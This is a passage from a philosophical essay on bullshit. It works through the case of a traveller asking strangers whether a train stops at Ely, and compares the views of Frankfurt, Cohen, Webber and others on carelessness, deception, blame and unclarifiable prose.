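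The traveller may not be able to keep even the weaker assumption, that Cal won't say what he believes to be false. If Cal says yes to everything, he would have said yes even if he had read on the board that the train did not stop at Ely. If he is merely idle, he might pass on what the board said whenever he had read it. The traveller can then keep the weaker assumption, but it may not help him much. Suppose Cal has read the board for half the trains, is right about 90% of those, and says yes to all the others. He will say yes to 95 of every 100 trains that stop and 55 of every 100 that don't, so with equal numbers of each, a "yes" from him is 63% likely to be true. If he has read the board for only one train in ten, the figure falls to 52%. A "no" from this Cal would be as reliable as one from Dee, because he would say it only when he had looked.

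Webber also recommends challenging suspected bullshitters with a question like Black's, about whether they believe what they said. If Ben says yes, he becomes a liar. Webber thinks Ben has good reason to avoid this, because lying would damage his credibility more than bullshitting does. But that damage may not worry a man who is talking to a stranger he will never see again.

### Blame for deceiving and blame for carelessness

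Ben and Cal may leave the traveller equally likely to miss his stop, but he can blame Cal only for carelessness, while he can blame Ben for both carelessness and deception. Ann also deceived the traveller, but she was not careless about the facts.

Blame for carelessness can be more serious than blame for deception, because it grows with what the hearer stood to lose. Webber thinks lying is generally worse than bullshitting, but says that bullshit medical advice is worse than a lie told to keep a party a surprise. If the traveller were hurrying to a hospital in Ely, Cal's answer would be much worse but no more deceptive.

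*Bullshit Advertising* defines bullshitting as culpable intellectual negligence. A bullshitter puts some competing interest ahead of an impartial interest in the truth, without an excuse, and does not believe that what he explicitly says is false. The paper illustrates the condition about excuses by changing a real case. In 2006, militants in Gaza kidnapped two journalists and forced them at gunpoint to declare on video that they had converted to Islam. Suppose the militants had instead made the journalists say that a certain verse of the Koran was true, and the journalists had no idea what was in it. They would have put survival ahead of truth, but nobody would accuse them of bullshitting.

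This definition fits Ben, whose wish to be admired competes with any interest he has in being right. It fits Cal less easily, because no competing wish seems to explain his lack of interest in the truth at that moment. We could say he wants to save effort, but people are often negligent without wanting anything in particular. The definition also makes us decide whether a speaker is to blame before we can decide whether he is bullshitting. It would be simpler to say that the journalists spoke without regard to the truth and had an excellent excuse.

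Reitsma thinks bullshitters deserve extra blame for the time other people spend exposing them, and compares this to punishing an offence more severely when it is harder to detect. Winnie seems to deserve the extra blame, because she can always say that her commercial never claimed the pill was safe. But it would be unfair to Cal, who said outright that the train stops and would admit at once that he had no idea.

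Some people might blame the traveller. *Bullshit Advertising* discusses Scott Kimbrough's suggestion that we feel contempt rather than sympathy for the victims of bullshit because they have let themselves be lazy. The paper replies that someone who sends his bank details to a fraudster may have been foolish, but the fraudster has still wronged him. Blaming the traveller is even harder to justify, because he was not foolish.

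### Bullshit by honest authors

All three classifications sort people by their state of mind, but Cohen was interested in a kind of bullshit that readers can identify without knowing anything about the author. He called it "unclarifiable", meaning that it is obscure and can't be made clear without becoming unrecognisable as a version of what it said. Cohen suggests testing a statement by adding or removing the word "not". If the result is just as plausible as the original, the statement was unclear. Cal's answer easily passes this test for clarity, because if he had said that the train doesn't stop, the traveller would have looked for another one.

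An honest person can write unclarifiable prose by mistake, just as they can say something false by mistake. Cohen quotes a sentence about dialectic by the French philosopher Étienne Balibar that he considers a perfect example of bullshit, but adds that he knows Balibar to be an honest thinker. The philosopher Michael Otsuka suggested to Cohen that this can happen because many academics want to be profound. When they write clearly, even they can see that the result isn't profound, but when they write obscurely, it is hard for anyone to show that it isn't.

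*What's Wrong with Bullshit* has a similar-looking example. The psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan ended a 1973 television interview with two sentences that are nearly meaningless in translation and not much clearer in French. When a colleague later asked what he meant, he is supposed to have said that he chose the words for their assonance. If the story is true, Lacan was as indifferent to truth as Cal, while Balibar was trying to say something true. Classifying the speakers would separate them, but a reader struggling with either text might have much the same complaint.

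Cohen recommends criticising the text, which everyone can see, rather than the author's hidden state of mind. He thinks this is more courteous and avoids accusing innocent people. It is good advice about philosophy books, but it would not help the traveller, because the fault lies in how Cal came to say "Yes, it does", not in the words themselves. The words may even be true, in which case Cohen would say that they could not be bullshit in his sense.

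Some philosophers would rather not call unclarifiable prose bullshit. Easwaran points out that we already have the word "nonsense" for it, and thinks it more useful to keep "bullshit" for something that depends on the speaker's state of mind, as lying does. Frankfurt told Cohen, in a passage that *Bullshit Advertising* quotes, that statements responsible authorities have accepted for generations might turn out to have hidden flaws that make them unclarifiable. He thought it would be unfair to apply "bullshit", a term of serious abuse, to people who had done their best. These are reasonable proposals about how to use the word, but neither Easwaran nor Frankfurt denies that honest authors can produce prose with the fault Cohen describes.

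*What's Wrong with Bullshit* objects more generally that defining bullshit by a fault such as indifference makes it "a mere symptom of a greater evil". This isn't decisive, since doctors have good reasons to classify some symptoms by their causes, but it draws attention to what happens after the indifferent speaker has gone. If the traveller sincerely passes Cal's answer on to his wife, he is like Dee in all three facts about speakers. Yet if his wife knew where he got it, she would have no more reason to rely on his answer than on Cal's.
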